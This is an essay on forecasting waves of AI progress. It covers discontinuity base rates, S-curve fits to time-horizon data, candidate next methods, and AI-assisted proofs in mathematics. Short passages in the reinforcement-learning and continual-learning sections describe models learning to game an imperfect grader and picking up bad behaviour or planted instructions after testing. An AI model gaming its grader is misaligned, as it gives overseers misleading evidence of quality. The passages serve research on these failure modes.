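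The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The aircraft, a converted bomber, averaged 106 knots, 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Ships had held the earlier records. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following the range of aircraft, but not by following the Atlantic record alone.

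As with o1-preview, the size of the Great Eastern's jump depends on the baseline. The ship was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But ship sizes also fit a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Several famous advances caused no jump of ten years or more. Penicillin caused no such jump in American deaths from syphilis, which other treatments were already reducing. Neither of the study's two AI trends had one. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in error rates, although that trend was based on only two earlier years of the contest.

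Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Spread over the years the data cover, that is a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. The jumps still made up 14% of all the progress in an average trend. AI Impacts regards its frequencies as loose upper bounds, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. They also followed some trends for only a limited period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would make the frequencies too low.

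According to AI Impacts' breakdown, 73 of the 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress were in 16 trends that track a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The six trends closest to a product's main performance had two jumps, neither large. If AI is similar, jumps should be more common in a single skill than in a broad capability index, but six trends are weak evidence for that.

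Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had such changes, and in fourteen of those at least one coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The researchers noticed this pattern on a quick look and did not test it. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should think it more likely that progress will stay fast rather than return to its old rate.

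### A base rate from an unselected list

A base rate is how often an event has happened in the past, which forecasters use as a starting probability. Estimating one for jumps requires a sample of technologies that weren't chosen because they had jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read briefly about each, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its progress had included a jump, or discontinuity. He thought that 19 had one, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, so by his count 24% of the technologies had a big one.

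Sempere then guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. For the technologies with a big discontinuity, he counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's start if later, until the discontinuity. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that will have such a jump at some point. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a given technology is one of those gives about 0.1% a year.

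We can partly check the guess of a third. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. But one of its researchers thought that 4 in 50 might be too high, because some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, and a category that broad will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories in his data and 24% of the narrow ones, but 12 cases are too few to rule out the objection.

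He acknowledged that a person interested in discontinuities is likely to see too many, so his own judgement may also have pushed the number up. But he thought that requiring a clear earlier trend excluded some real cases. For example, AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press as large and robust, because the data on earlier prices are poor.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with about a 2% chance each year if one is coming. He said he had not derived these figures in a principled way. He raised his estimate partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models, though other forecasters disputed this. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier language model, but its error in predicting text was close to what the trend from smaller models implied.

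### A base rate for waves of AI

AI Impacts and Sempere counted advances worth a century of earlier progress, but a wave can begin with a much smaller advance, so neither study gives the chance of another wave. AlexNet, for example, started a wave but fell far short of AI Impacts' threshold. AI's own history is the closest record of how often waves happen.

The simplest calculation assumes that waves start at random, at a constant average rate and independently of each other. If n waves have started in T years, the chance that at least one more will start in the next t years is

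P = 1 − e^(−nt/T)

Suppose that deep learning in 2012, large language models and reasoning models are the only waves since 2012. Then n is 3, T is 14 and nt/T for the next two years is 0.43, so P is 35%. Someone who also counts agents and the game-playing systems that led to AlphaGo has five waves and gets 51%. The period matters as much as the count:

| Waves counted | Period | Chance of a new wave within two years |
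|---|---|---|
| Deep learning only | 2012–2026 | 13% |
| Symbolic programs, expert systems, deep learning, language models, reasoning models, agents | 1956–2026 | 16% |
| Deep learning, language models, reasoning models | 2012–2026 | 35% |
| The same three, AlphaGo's predecessors and agents | 2012–2026 | 51% |
| Language models, reasoning models, agents | 2020–2026 | 63% |

Three events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, even if the rate is constant. With three waves since 2012, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of another wave within two years runs from 8% to 71%.

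The rate has almost certainly not been constant. If waves had been starting at three per 14 years since the expert systems of 1980, the chance of a gap as long as the one before 2012 would have been about 0.1%. Counting from 2012 also biases the rate upward, because people pick that year for the wave that began then. Without that wave, the count is two in 14 years, and the chance of a new wave within two years falls to 25%.

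Waves also depend on earlier ones. Developers made reasoning models by training language models further, and today's agents use both. A wave can speed up the next by providing technology to build on and by attracting money and researchers. It can also delay the next by using up the easiest improvements. The formula accounts for neither effect, and it gives the same answer the day after a wave begins as after ten years without one.

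The count of waves is least reliable for the most recent period, because a wave takes time to recognise. In September 2024, o1-preview was still within the range that the old trend allowed, and the change became clear only three months later, with a second model. A wave that begins late in a two-year forecast may therefore not be visible before the forecast period ends.

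## Reasons to expect further waves, and reasons for doubt

The usual reason to expect another wave is that S-curves stack: each method improves quickly and then slows, and a newer method takes over before overall progress stops. This explains why another wave might come, which a count of past waves does not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the airspeed record grew through such a stack. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then ramjets, and each type improved until it neared its limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since then, because there was too little economic and regulatory will to develop anything faster. Progress can therefore stop while better methods are still physically possible.

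### The stacked S-curve model

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues applied this idea to METR's time horizons. They treated capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

B and R are logistic functions of a model's release date t, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. R is zero for a model without reasoning. The curves multiply because reasoning adds more to a strong base model. If reasoning makes the horizon five times as long, it adds 8 minutes to a base of 2 minutes and 80 minutes to a base of 20.

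They also proved a theorem about a simpler case, the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, every curve grows exponentially, so their product does too, at the sum of their rates. Each curve stops adding to the growth once it passes its own inflection point. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can rise at most fourfold.

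With three widely spaced curves, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, then almost to 0. On a chart with a dozen or so noisy measurements, this slowing growth can look exponential until the last curve levels off.

The theorem assumes that every method contributes from the start, even before anyone has invented it. The model fitted to METR's data is more realistic, because its factor for reasoning stays at 1, which leaves capability unchanged, until reasoning arrives. Growth in that model can therefore speed up when a new method appears.

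Ge and colleagues fitted S-curves to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A single curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. With two curves, the inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The two-curve model's projections are similar to those of METR's exponential until early July 2026, and then level off.

### Testing the fits

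The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the inflection point. The single curve's inflection point was in June, and GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve was still rising, so its value in June was lower than that, and its ceiling must be below about 4 hours 34 minutes. The curve typically misses the measured horizons by only about five minutes, which makes little difference to this limit.

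Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models, had already passed that ceiling when the paper came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model. The margin is small and the estimate is very uncertain, but it comes from METR's older task suite, which also produced the fitted data.

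Claude Opus 4.6 provides a stronger test. METR measured its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than two and a half times the ceiling, but METR had changed its task suite by then, so the comparison is less exact. If the new suite raised every horizon by half, the ceiling would be just under 7 hours, still below METR's estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes from private tasks alone. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve lower the 11 hours 59 minutes by up to 35%, to about 7 hours 48 minutes. Several corrections together could bring the estimate under the ceiling, but the single curve's early plateau now looks very unlikely.

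The single curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models most of the weight. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-4's 4-minute horizon by 100% adds only 16. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight.

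Even a fair comparison would have trouble detecting a ceiling early. A logistic curve starts out looking exponential, then falls below that exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at the inflection point. METR's margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement can hardly reveal the gap before the inflection point. Astral Codex Ten gives two older examples of forecasters who expected a trend to level off sooner than it did: United Nations projections of falling birth rates and forecasts of solar power.

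The paper's two-curve model allowed rapid growth until July 2026, so an AI model from February cannot refute its plateau. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, therefore overstated the case when it wrote that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had effectively debunked the paper on the day it appeared. METR's time horizons cannot settle whether growth has plateaued after July either, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

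Other measures give the two-curve model little support so far. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate has halved by its inflection point, so under the model some slowing should have been visible by June. Epoch AI reports that the ECI record rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. That is about 17 points a year, slightly faster than the average since April 2024. This counts against the model if equal steps on the ECI roughly match equal percentage gains in the horizon. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 in September also makes a general plateau less likely, though one benchmark cannot rule it out.

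The separation of reasoning models from base models has held up better. It resembles the pair of straight lines that predicted best in Epoch AI's comparison of curves. But that comparison mainly tested for acceleration, and its quadratic and logarithmic curves could bend upward but not downward.

*Position*, the conference version of Ge and colleagues' paper, still claims that the inflection point has passed and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Their claim that exponential growth will end if breakthroughs stop is the most likely to hold up. They leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, because the data are not enough to tell.

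For someone with no theory of what drives the trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

P = s / (T + s)

Counting from 2019, T is 7 and the chance of an end within two years is 22%. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 gives about 13%, and counting from the first reasoning model in 2024 gives 50%. The estimate depends on which starting year the forecaster chooses, as does the base rate for waves.

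### Continuing a trend or rising above it

If progress consists of stacked S-curves, a new wave need not make it any faster. Suppose each wave multiplies the time horizon by the same factor and waves arrive at regular intervals. Then, averaged over several waves:

doubling time = interval between waves × log 2 / log(gain per wave)

An eightfold gain every 24 months gives a doubling time of 8 months. Another eightfold gain that arrives on schedule only continues that trend. Progress rises above the trend if the gain is larger or the wave comes early. With an eightfold gain every 12 months, the doubling time falls to 4 months.

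A forecast that extends an exponential trend may therefore already include the next wave. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's forecast this way, as an implicit prediction that new breakthroughs will keep coming. Adding a boost for the next wave would count it twice, unless there is reason to think it will be larger or come sooner than the trend implies.

The two cases are hard to tell apart while they are happening. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reviewed the releases of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos followed two months later with much stronger hacking skills. He concluded that an acceleration might have begun at Anthropic, but it was too early to tell. Frequent releases can feel like faster progress even if each one is a smaller step.

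### More effort, harder ideas

The search for new methods has grown enormously since AlexNet, and developers can now try old ideas on a much larger scale than their inventors could.

The best objection is that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in several fields and found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry sustained the doubling by adding researchers.

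Growing research effort can offset the rising difficulty of finding new AI methods. Suppose each new method takes twice as much research as the one before. If research effort doubles every two years, a new method arrives about every two years. If effort stops growing, each gap is twice as long as the last. So there is good reason to expect further waves as long as budgets for researchers and compute keep growing, but that growth alone doesn't imply that waves will come faster.

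Nobody knows how much harder each new AI method is to find than the last. The field may also have a limited stock of old ideas that work once there is enough compute.

### Unused potential

A new method can bring rapid gains at first if the chips, data or trained models it needs already exist. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Reasoning is an example. Jason Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that existing language models solved more problems when the prompt included worked steps, so models had some of this ability more than two years before o1-preview.

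Models can still do more than their usual settings allow. OpenAI, for example, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 with two changes. But a forecaster can count such a gain only once, because it raises capability without making it grow faster afterwards.

According to the hardware argument, developing an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 10 chips to run. When training ends, the same chips can run 10,000 copies. If the model is the first that can do a person's job, the company gains thousands of artificial workers almost at once.

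AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, replies that nearly all software is easy to copy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Likewise, 10,000 copies of a new model would usually replace 10,000 copies of its predecessor. Copying therefore magnifies a jump in progress only if the new software is itself much better than the old.

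AI Impacts also doubts that easy improvements stay unused for long, because if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using as much of it as they could. This argument is persuasive for methods they know about, but it barely applies to an undiscovered method, which could suddenly make better use of the same chips.

### Usefulness thresholds

A model can become much more useful without any new method if small gains in reliability make longer tasks possible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about tasks where the plan is known and the model only has to carry out the steps correctly. If each step succeeds with probability p and every step must be right, the longest task with at least an even chance of success has

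n = log 0.5 / log p

steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Each time the error rate halves, the task length roughly doubles.

Real tasks do not follow the formula exactly, because an agent can notice and correct mistakes and some steps are much harder than others. Progress at a 50% success rate may also be of little use for work that must be reliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. METR's alternative curves suggest that recent models' 80% horizons could be at most twice as long, which would still leave Opus 4.5's below a fifth of its 50% horizon.

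AI Impacts has an economic objection. If guns became a hundred times as useful once bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would foresee the gain and spend more to reach that speed early, up to almost a hundred times the old cost. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers' value for money would rise much less, because the better gun would also be far more expensive.

The objection is weaker when developers do not know where the threshold is, or when they cross it as a side effect of other work. Thresholds also differ from job to job, so many small ones may add up to gradual change. Users may see a new wave when a familiar method becomes reliable enough for their work, even if the measured trend in capability does not change.

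### The "jolting technologies" hypothesis

Some people expect AI progress to accelerate continually. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes that shorter delays between idea and product, together with AI improvements that build on one another, could produce such a pattern. He looks for it in the third derivative of capability. The first derivative is the speed of progress, the second is its acceleration, and the third, which he calls the jolt, is the rate at which the acceleration changes. His measure of a jolt is

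J = C‴ / C

where C is capability and C‴ is its third derivative. A positive J is supposed to distinguish jolting from ordinary exponential growth, but it cannot do so. For the exponential C = eᵏᵗ, the third derivative is k³eᵏᵗ, so J equals k³, which is positive whenever capability is growing. It is positive even for C = t³, although that curve takes longer and longer to double.

An S-curve can also pass the test, because the third derivative of a logistic curve is positive until the curve reaches about 21% of its ceiling, and again above 79%, as progress levels off. A doubling time that keeps shrinking would be a more useful sign, and Orban recognises that a positive jolt does not guarantee one.

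The hypothesis also still needs testing on real measurements, as Orban says, because he tested his detection method only on simulated data. In the noisiest simulations, the method found 85% of the true jolts and raised a false alarm in 15% of the other cases. At those rates, if one real series in ten contained a jolt, only about 39% of the method's alarms would be correct.

Real benchmark scores would be hard to use because estimating a third derivative magnifies errors. The simplest estimate combines four equally spaced scores as y₄ − 3y₃ + 3y₂ − y₁. If the errors in the scores are independent and equally large, the result's error is about 4.5 times that of one score. Epoch AI's comparison of curves supports a faster rate of progress since reasoning models appeared, but one change of rate is much weaker evidence than Orban's hypothesis needs, because he predicts an acceleration that keeps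 increasing.

### One missing insight

Another argument for a very large wave is that general intelligence depends on a single simple idea that researchers have yet to find. AI Impacts lists several reasons to think so, including that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly and that the kinds of thinking needed for Go might be enough for many other intellectual tasks. In another version of the argument, deep learning is already that idea and needs only adjustment and more hardware.

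AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused large jumps. To expect a jump from AI, a forecaster would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other inventions. Evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps would also help, but AI Impacts had not found that they do.

Those who expect a sudden jump in AI capability sometimes compare intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out below a critical mass and grows explosively above it. On this view, a system that lacks one essential part may be worth little, so it gives no warning of the jump that comes when the part is added. Paul Christiano argued instead in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI system, someone will probably be able to build a slightly worse one, which will already be valuable.

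Progress since 2018 fits Christiano's account better. Language models were useful before they could reason at length, and reasoning models were useful before agents could work for hours. Each advance improved the systems without filling every gap. This does not prove that the remaining gaps will also close one at a time, but those who think the last step will be different now have the burden of proof.

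### A break near human-level AI

AI Impacts examined eleven arguments for a large break in progress around the arrival of AGI and found none of them convincing, though it considered the question open. One argument is that humans are far more successful than other apes in some ways, although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small improvement in AI might also have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, whereas developers who aim directly at such skills would probably get weaker versions first. It adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

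A second argument is that machines' skills are uneven. A machine must be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace a person completely, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people can use the machine's stronger skills before then, as drivers already do with computer navigation. It accepts that this doesn't always work, since a computer's speed doesn't help while a human is still steering.

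This exception matters for work done in stages, such as software development. Output could rise sharply once AI takes over the last stage that humans still do, even if AI capability had been improving smoothly.

AI Impacts also rejects the idea that AI overtakes humans at a single threshold, because people differ in skill and AI overtakes them on some tasks long before others. The organization would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow. But steady exponential progress can cross even a wide range in a few years.

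AI Impacts doubts that a break is likely largely because large jumps have been rare in other technologies. In 2018 it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Its later search found 88, but most were in narrow features of products, so the larger number weakens the case for rarity but doesn't overturn it. AI Impacts also said it would consider a break more likely if AI had recently made a substantial jump on a measure that developers had been trying to improve. The closest candidate, o1-preview, falls well short of the ten-year standard.

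## Comparing candidate forms of the next wave

Each recent wave of AI progress eased a limit of the one before. Pretraining removed the need for hand-labelled examples, for instance, and reasoning models could spend longer on harder problems. Forecasters can therefore look for candidates for the next wave by listing what the best current systems still fail at. For each failure, they can ask whether a larger or better-trained version of the same system would fix it and, if not, look for a change of method that might.

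Such lists go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer workflows. By September, OpenAI's agents were working for days on a single proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira caution that a failure measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date, so every entry needs a retest when new models come out. In late 2026, five weaknesses look hard to remove with scale alone:

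- Models stop learning when developers release them. Learning that continues in use, with lasting memory, would change that.
- Models improve fastest at work that a program can score. Reinforcement learning on long tasks with hard-to-check results could spread those gains to other work.
- A single agent can read only so much at once and tends to follow one line of thought. Large groups of agents could divide the work.
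- People still choose most of the questions that AI answers, and often the approach. Original discovery would mean that AI systems find both.
- Models handle text and code far better than space and motion. Models of the physical world might give robots the missing skills.

### Learning after deployment

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. During a task, the model can use the text in its context window, which is all it can take in at once, and an agent can also save notes to a file. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, which shows that what a model retains matters a great deal. But notes capture facts better than skills, and the model has to reread them every time.

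A model that kept learning would record its work and people's corrections, turn the useful parts into training examples, and adjust some of its weights. It would then retry older tasks to check that it could still do them. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that human workers are valuable largely because they build up context and learn from their own mistakes. Such a model could start a job as a mediocre assistant and have learned the company's work thoroughly six months later.

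Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues built a small version of this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote study notes about it, trained on the notes and answered questions without seeing the passage. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. The model got 47.0% of the questions right, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 32.7% with no training. As it learned more passages, it did worse on questions about earlier ones.

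Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because new training changes weights that also store old knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by adjusting all its weights, and its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. They then changed only the memory slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the facts just as well, and its score fell by only 11%. Both experiments used small models and factual texts, so it is uncertain whether the methods would let a large model build up skill over months of work.

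Even a technical solution would leave developers with a testing problem. They now test a model before release, but a model that keeps changing could pick up bad behavior, or an instruction planted by an attacker, after testing ends.

An early sign of this wave would be a model whose success rate on a company's recurring work rises month after month without a new release. To check whether the improvement comes only from better notes, testers could give the same notes to a fresh copy of the model and see if it does as well.

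### Reinforcement learning on work that is hard to check

A business plan can't be checked automatically the way a sum or a piece of code can, and its results may take years to appear. One proposed substitute is a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer should contain. Experts or a model write the rubric, another model grades each attempt against it, and the grades serve as the reward in training. On a long task, the grader can also score intermediate steps, so that a model that makes a mistake in the ninth hour can still learn from the first eight. If this worked well, models might improve at management or legal work as quickly as they have at programming.

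Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tried it on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, their best model scored about 30% higher than one whose grader had given each answer a single overall mark during training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek went further with written mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer does not show that the argument is sound. DeepSeek trained one model to find errors in proofs, added a check that those errors were real, and used the resulting scores to train a model that writes proofs. With a large amount of inference compute, the proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics contest. Proofs are easier to grade than business plans, because experts usually agree on whether a proof is right.

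A model trained this way may learn to please the grader instead of doing good work. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained models against an imperfect grader and used another grader to stand in for true quality, which followed this curve:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality, and α and β are constants that depend on the imperfect grader. The distance d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. R peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β, so a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained. The imperfect grader's score can keep rising while true quality falls, so the developer needs another way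 to detect the decline.

Models also learn slowly from long tasks. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and only about 0.08 bits on average when the model succeeds 1% of the time. Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that each bit therefore requires far more compute as tasks grow from minutes to hours. Grading intermediate steps helps, but it gives the model more chances to exploit a weak grader.

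This wave will have arrived when models start to improve as quickly in fields without automatic scoring as they do in code. Experts who played no part in the training should judge the work without knowing which of it came from a model. If the training scores rise but these experts see no improvement, the model has learned to get higher scores from its grader without producing better work.

### Large groups of agents

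In a typical group, a coordinating agent divides up a problem and gives each part to an agent with its own context window. The agents share their findings, criticise one another's work and build on what survives, while the coordinator closes unpromising lines and reassigns the agents. Together they can take in more material than one agent can, and they can try many approaches at once. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

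1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 0.1%, ten attempts give a 1% chance, a thousand give 63%, and ten thousand make success almost certain.

But someone still has to recognise the successful attempts. Suppose about 10 of 10,000 attempts are right, and a reviewer accepts all of those along with 1% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts about 100 wrong answers, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Mathematicians can avoid this problem with software that checks proofs, but most fields have no equivalent.

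OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is the largest demonstration so far. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on a related problem. In the main run, ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and ten million dollars for the run.

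Size alone doesn't explain such results. The Claude model that improved the bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in August coordinated only about sixty agents. They wrote 31 million tokens, roughly a four-thousandth of the larger group's total. Both companies also used unreleased models, so it is hard to tell how much the groups contributed and how much came from better models.

A fair test gives a single agent the same model and budget as the group. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group beat a single agent by 90% on an internal research test, but its groups typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. Yubin Kim and colleagues kept the budgets equal in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which covers 180 combinations of model, task and organisation. Groups with a coordinator did 81% better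 than a single agent on financial analysis, where the parts are easy to separate. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every form of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Newer models may coordinate better, but work that has to happen in sequence will always be difficult to divide.

The sign to look for is ordinary customers getting better results from a group of agents than from a single agent on the same budget, on tasks that have no automatic checker.

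### Original discovery in mathematics and science

This candidate has at least partly arrived in mathematics. A model suggests an idea, tries it on simple cases, and writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, and the model repairs the proof and tries again. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Somebody still has to check separately that the statement at the top of the file is the problem people care about, because Lean cannot.

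Claims made without such checks have often turned out to be smaller than announced. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) recounts that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with solving ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when the model had found overlooked work online. Ten days later the company Harmonic announced a solution to another Erdős problem. The proof passed a computer check, but it solved the easier of two versions of the problem, and Erdős had accidentally left out a condition that would have made the problem harder.

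#### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, including some that he does not yet fully understand.

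The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
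- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Hindustan Times wrote a few days later that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported checking the statement, but the third of these checks had already covered it. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) adds that one team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a more general version for a family of related functions.

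In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, called the announcement historic. It expects human understanding to take hard work and says it will not hurry its evaluation. There is very little reason left to doubt the hypothesis, but mathematicians cannot yet explain why it is true.

#### Fluid flow

The equations that OpenAI's agents worked on describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes over time:

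∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here p is the pressure (with the fluid's density set to 1), ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. Another condition keeps the fluid's volume constant. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down in finite time, with some quantity growing without limit.

In early September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved breakdown for a fluid with no viscosity and a smooth outside force, and formalised the proof in Lean. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, called it a remarkable achievement. He explained that the proof repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow, and that the flow amplifies each one until it dominates. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach earlier. A day later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced breakdown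 with viscosity and a smooth force. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed breakdown with viscosity and no outside force, which is the case most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof, but the two do not fully match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of them line by line in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One estimate in the written version controls m derivatives of the output using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both an estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no assurance about the individual steps of the 166-page text, though they accept that the code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

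#### The 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from the same unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. That is fewer than one group for every ten problems, although one group can answer several problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of the computation behind ChatGPT Pro.

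The manuscripts include claims about famous questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions the Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science, and a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Many of the proofs come with Lean versions, but OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The certified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true even if the manuscript's argument is faulty.

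| Result (2026) | Formal check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More than 66% of the zeta zeros on the critical line (August) | Complete in Lean; another proof reached the same bounds | The Riemann proof goes further, though it does not settle how many zeros are unrepeated |
| Breakdown without viscosity, with a force (September) | Complete in Lean | A clearer written account |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a force (September) | Complete in Lean | Human review of the written proof, which differs from the code |
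| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October) | Many, but not all | Independent review, especially of proofs without Lean versions |
| Riemann Hypothesis (November) | Statement and proof certified by outsiders | An explanation that people can follow |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without a force (November) | Incomplete in late November | Release of a numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

#### How original, and how far beyond mathematics?

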